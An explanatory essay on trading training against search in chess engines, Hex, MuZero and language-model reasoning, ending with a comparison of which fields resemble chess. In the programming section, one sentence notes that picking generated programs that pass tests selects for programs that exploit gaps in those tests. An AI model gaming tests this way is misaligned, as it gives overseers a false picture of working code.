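Carlini's estimated rating of 3300 for Stockfish in classical games is an extrapolation. He measured 3180 at 30 seconds per move and assumed a gain of 70 points each time the thinking time tripled, which gave about 3350 at the roughly six minutes per move of a classical game. He then subtracted 50 points for diminishing returns. That may be too little, because the gain per tripling had already fallen from about 125 points between 1 and 10 seconds to 71 between 10 and 30. But even a rating of 3180 would mean an expected score of 90 percent against a player rated 2800, if the two ratings were on the same scale.

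It is unclear how much of the 720 points from software came from search and how much from learning, because Carlini's changes to Crafty included late-move reductions, better quiescence search and a neural evaluation. *Measuring hardware overhang* helps to separate the two because it describes earlier tests of Stockfish 8, which had a hand-written evaluation. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8's rating fell from 3400 to about 3000 when computing power was cut to the level of a 1997 desktop. Better search and better hand-written rules would therefore probably have been enough to beat Kasparov on the hardware of the time. Learned evaluation then added more, including the 130 points Stockfish gained from its first neural network.

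Better software also comes partly from more computation. Monroe and colleagues note that the Stockfish project uses thousands of processor cores to test more than 10,000 possible improvements a year. Its networks depend on computation even more, because the developers train them on over 100 billion positions that Lc0 networks have evaluated. If each evaluation took 7.6 billion operations, as it does in Leela-CF, a Pentium Pro doing 200 million operations a second would have needed about 120,000 years to produce the data. Nobody could have trained a network like Stockfish's this way in 1996, even though a computer from that year can run one.

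Better methods have saved computation in Go as well. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Eric Jang, a robotics researcher who rebuilt the Go program AlphaGo, says KataGo cut the computation needed to train a strong Go program from scratch 40-fold.

### How much search can training replace?

Developers can use computation to train a network or to search with it. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much of one can replace the other in Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a diamond-shaped board, each trying to connect two opposite sides. He trained about 200 networks by AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. He used MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of up to 9×9, as a fixed standard for comparison.

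In the range where networks were improving, ten times as much computation added about 500 Elo points. Doubling it added about 150, enough to win roughly two-thirds of games. Jones then varied the size of the search on the 9×9 board from 1 to 512 positions. For each tenfold increase in training computation, a network could reach the same strength with about a fifteenth of the search. A network that needed 225 positions per move would need 15 after ten times as much training. After a hundred times as much, it would need only one, which means playing without search.

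Training uses computation once, while search uses it on every move, so whether to train more or search more depends on how much the program will play. Suppose training takes as much computation as searching for a million moves. Training ten times as much would add the equivalent of nine million moves of search and reduce the computation for each later search by 14/15, so it would save computation overall after about 9.6 million moves. An engine that plays a few hundred tournament games would use less computation by searching more instead.

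Jones was surprised that search could substitute so easily for training, which uses far more computation in total. He reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all the positions that may come up. T82's late layers, for example, overrode some winning sacrifices, probably because similar moves are bad in most positions.

Other results in games are consistent with Jones's but have limits of their own. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes work by Neumann and Gros that found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. *Trading off compute in training and inference*, by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimates that tree search allows training and inference computation to be traded efficiently over a factor of about 40 in each direction. This range shrinks suddenly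 to nothing as a program approaches perfect play.

### The same trade in language models

For a language model, the counterpart of a longer search is longer written reasoning, which added about 1,500 rating points to Gemini 3 Flash's chess. Developers measure its length in tokens, the pieces of text a model writes. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. To score 70 percent, models with a tenth of the training computation needed 1.6 million tokens instead of 111,300, or about 14 times as many. This is close to Jones's factor of 15, although a comparison of different models on one benchmark cannot establish a general rate.

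Reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, seems to be much less efficient. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* examines the charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models. On AIME, a mathematics competition, 100 times as much written reasoning raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the larger gain would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning, so a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as a threefold increase in reasoning.

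Ord also cites Jones for the claim that a hundredfold increase in ordinary training matches a thousandfold increase in computation at use. But Jones found that each tenfold increase in training matches a 15-fold increase in computation at use, so a hundredfold increase matches a 225-fold one. The gap between ordinary training and reinforcement learning is therefore somewhat smaller than Ord suggests, but still large.

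Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that longer reasoning often gives a better return but questions the figure of 10,000. OpenAI had removed the numbers from one axis of its charts and plotted only a few points on each line, and better training methods may have improved the rate since then. In a study of much smaller training runs, changing the method more than doubled the gain from a given increase in reinforcement learning. The estimate is best read as describing OpenAI's early reasoning models.

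Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggests that reinforcement learning is less efficient for language models than for AlphaZero because they get less frequent feedback. AlphaZero's network learns from the search's choice on every move. A language model may write more than 100,000 tokens and then learn only whether the answer was right, which leaves unclear which tokens mattered. Patel overstates the point when he calls the search's choice "strictly better", since Lc0's search sometimes replaces a winning move with a drawing one. But the search is right often enough to provide far more information per game than the final result does.

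Knowing how much a model will search can also change how developers should train it. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, studied models that answer a question several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Suppose a model half the size succeeds 7 percent of the time. It can make 20 attempts with the same computation, which gives it a 77 percent chance. Roberts and colleagues fitted this trade-off to 106 models with 5 to 901 million parameters. They found that a developer who expects many attempts should train a smaller model on much more text than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. Small models they trained this way outperformed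 models trained by the usual rule, but the result may not hold for models much larger than those in the study.

Under the formula, a problem is solved if any attempt is correct, so there must be a way to recognise the correct one. Chess programs have an advantage here because the rules define checkmate.

### What chess provides

Four features of chess help both search and learning. Its rules are exact, so a search never reaches an impossible position. A computer can apply them hundreds of millions of times a second, so a program can simulate moves perfectly in very little time. Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, so training has a reliable result to learn from. A program can also play itself, which gives it unlimited practice against an opponent of its own strength.

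MuZero, a DeepMind program, shows what happens when a search has to do without the exact rules. In Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, it learns a substitute for them with a network in three parts:

1. The first part turns the board, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
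2. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
3. The third gives a policy and a value for each hidden state.

MuZero runs much the same search as AlphaZero, but on predicted states. Training compares its predictions up to five moves ahead with what happened and with the results of its own searches. These hidden states don't have to match the board, as long as they lead to the right predictions of policy, value and reward.

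MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. In Go, searching with MuZero's learned rules also worked as well as searching with the exact rules when both searches had up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training. The learned rules were therefore good enough for much deeper searches than those used in training.

Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041 percent of a human tester's, compared with 1,921 percent for the best earlier program, which learned without a model of the game. But more search helped much less than in Go, with gains levelling off at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggested that the learned model was less accurate in Atari. An inaccurate model would limit search because choosing the line with the best predicted outcome also favours lines whose outcomes the model overestimates.

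Search still mattered in Atari games, mainly during training. MuZero played well with a single simulation, presumably because its policy had already learned from earlier searches. When the researchers trained a similar network for *Ms. Pac-Man* without search, it learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score.

MuZero can search without being given the rules, but it still needs an exact game to practise in. Its main Atari version used 20 billion frames per game, or about ten years of continuous play at 60 frames a second. A second version reached a median human-normalised score of 731 percent with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play. Unless its developers could build a good simulator, a robot would have to collect such experience in the real world, where practice can't run faster than real time and mistakes can break things.

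### Which other kinds of work meet the conditions?

| | Exact rules | Free and perfect simulator | Clear result | Unlimited self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mathematics with a proof checker | Yes | Yes | When a proof succeeds | No opponent, but programs can generate problems |
| Programming with tests | Yes | Usually | Only as good as the tests | Only for programs that compete |
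| Open-ended work | No | Rarely | Often delayed or disputed | No |

Mathematics with a proof checker comes closest to chess. A checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. It can also apply a proposed step and report what remains to be proved, so a search can follow lines of proof much as an engine follows lines of play. But while a typical chess position has about 30 legal moves, a proof has no fixed list of next steps, because any intermediate result may be introduced. If a search fails, the statement may be false or the proof may lie deeper than the search reached. The checker also cannot verify that the formal statement means what its author intended.

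Epoch AI's 2026 post gives an example of learning replacing search in mathematics. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems that require checkable answers rather than full proofs. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only to about a third. Epoch AI estimates that the price of reaching a given score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

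Programming has exact rules, and most software is easy to simulate because a computer can run it. The result is harder to judge, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input. Generating many candidates and keeping one that passes makes such failures more likely, because this also selects for programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

Chess engines are unusually well suited to automated programming because a match tests the whole program. For example, when language models adapted Stockfish to the Pentium, it gained 350 points, which it could not have done just by passing a badly written test. Most software can't be tested against an opponent, so a developer has to decide what to test.

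Open-ended work, such as choosing a research topic or running a company, meets few of the conditions. In 2026 Eric Jang had AI models run part of the research on his Go program. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, they were good at implementing and running experiments and at tuning settings, but struggled to choose the next question and to abandon dead ends. Settings are easy to judge because a researcher can change one, rerun the experiment and compare the results. A research question is harder to judge because it may take many experiments to prove worthwhile, and nobody can then rerun the project with a different question for comparison.
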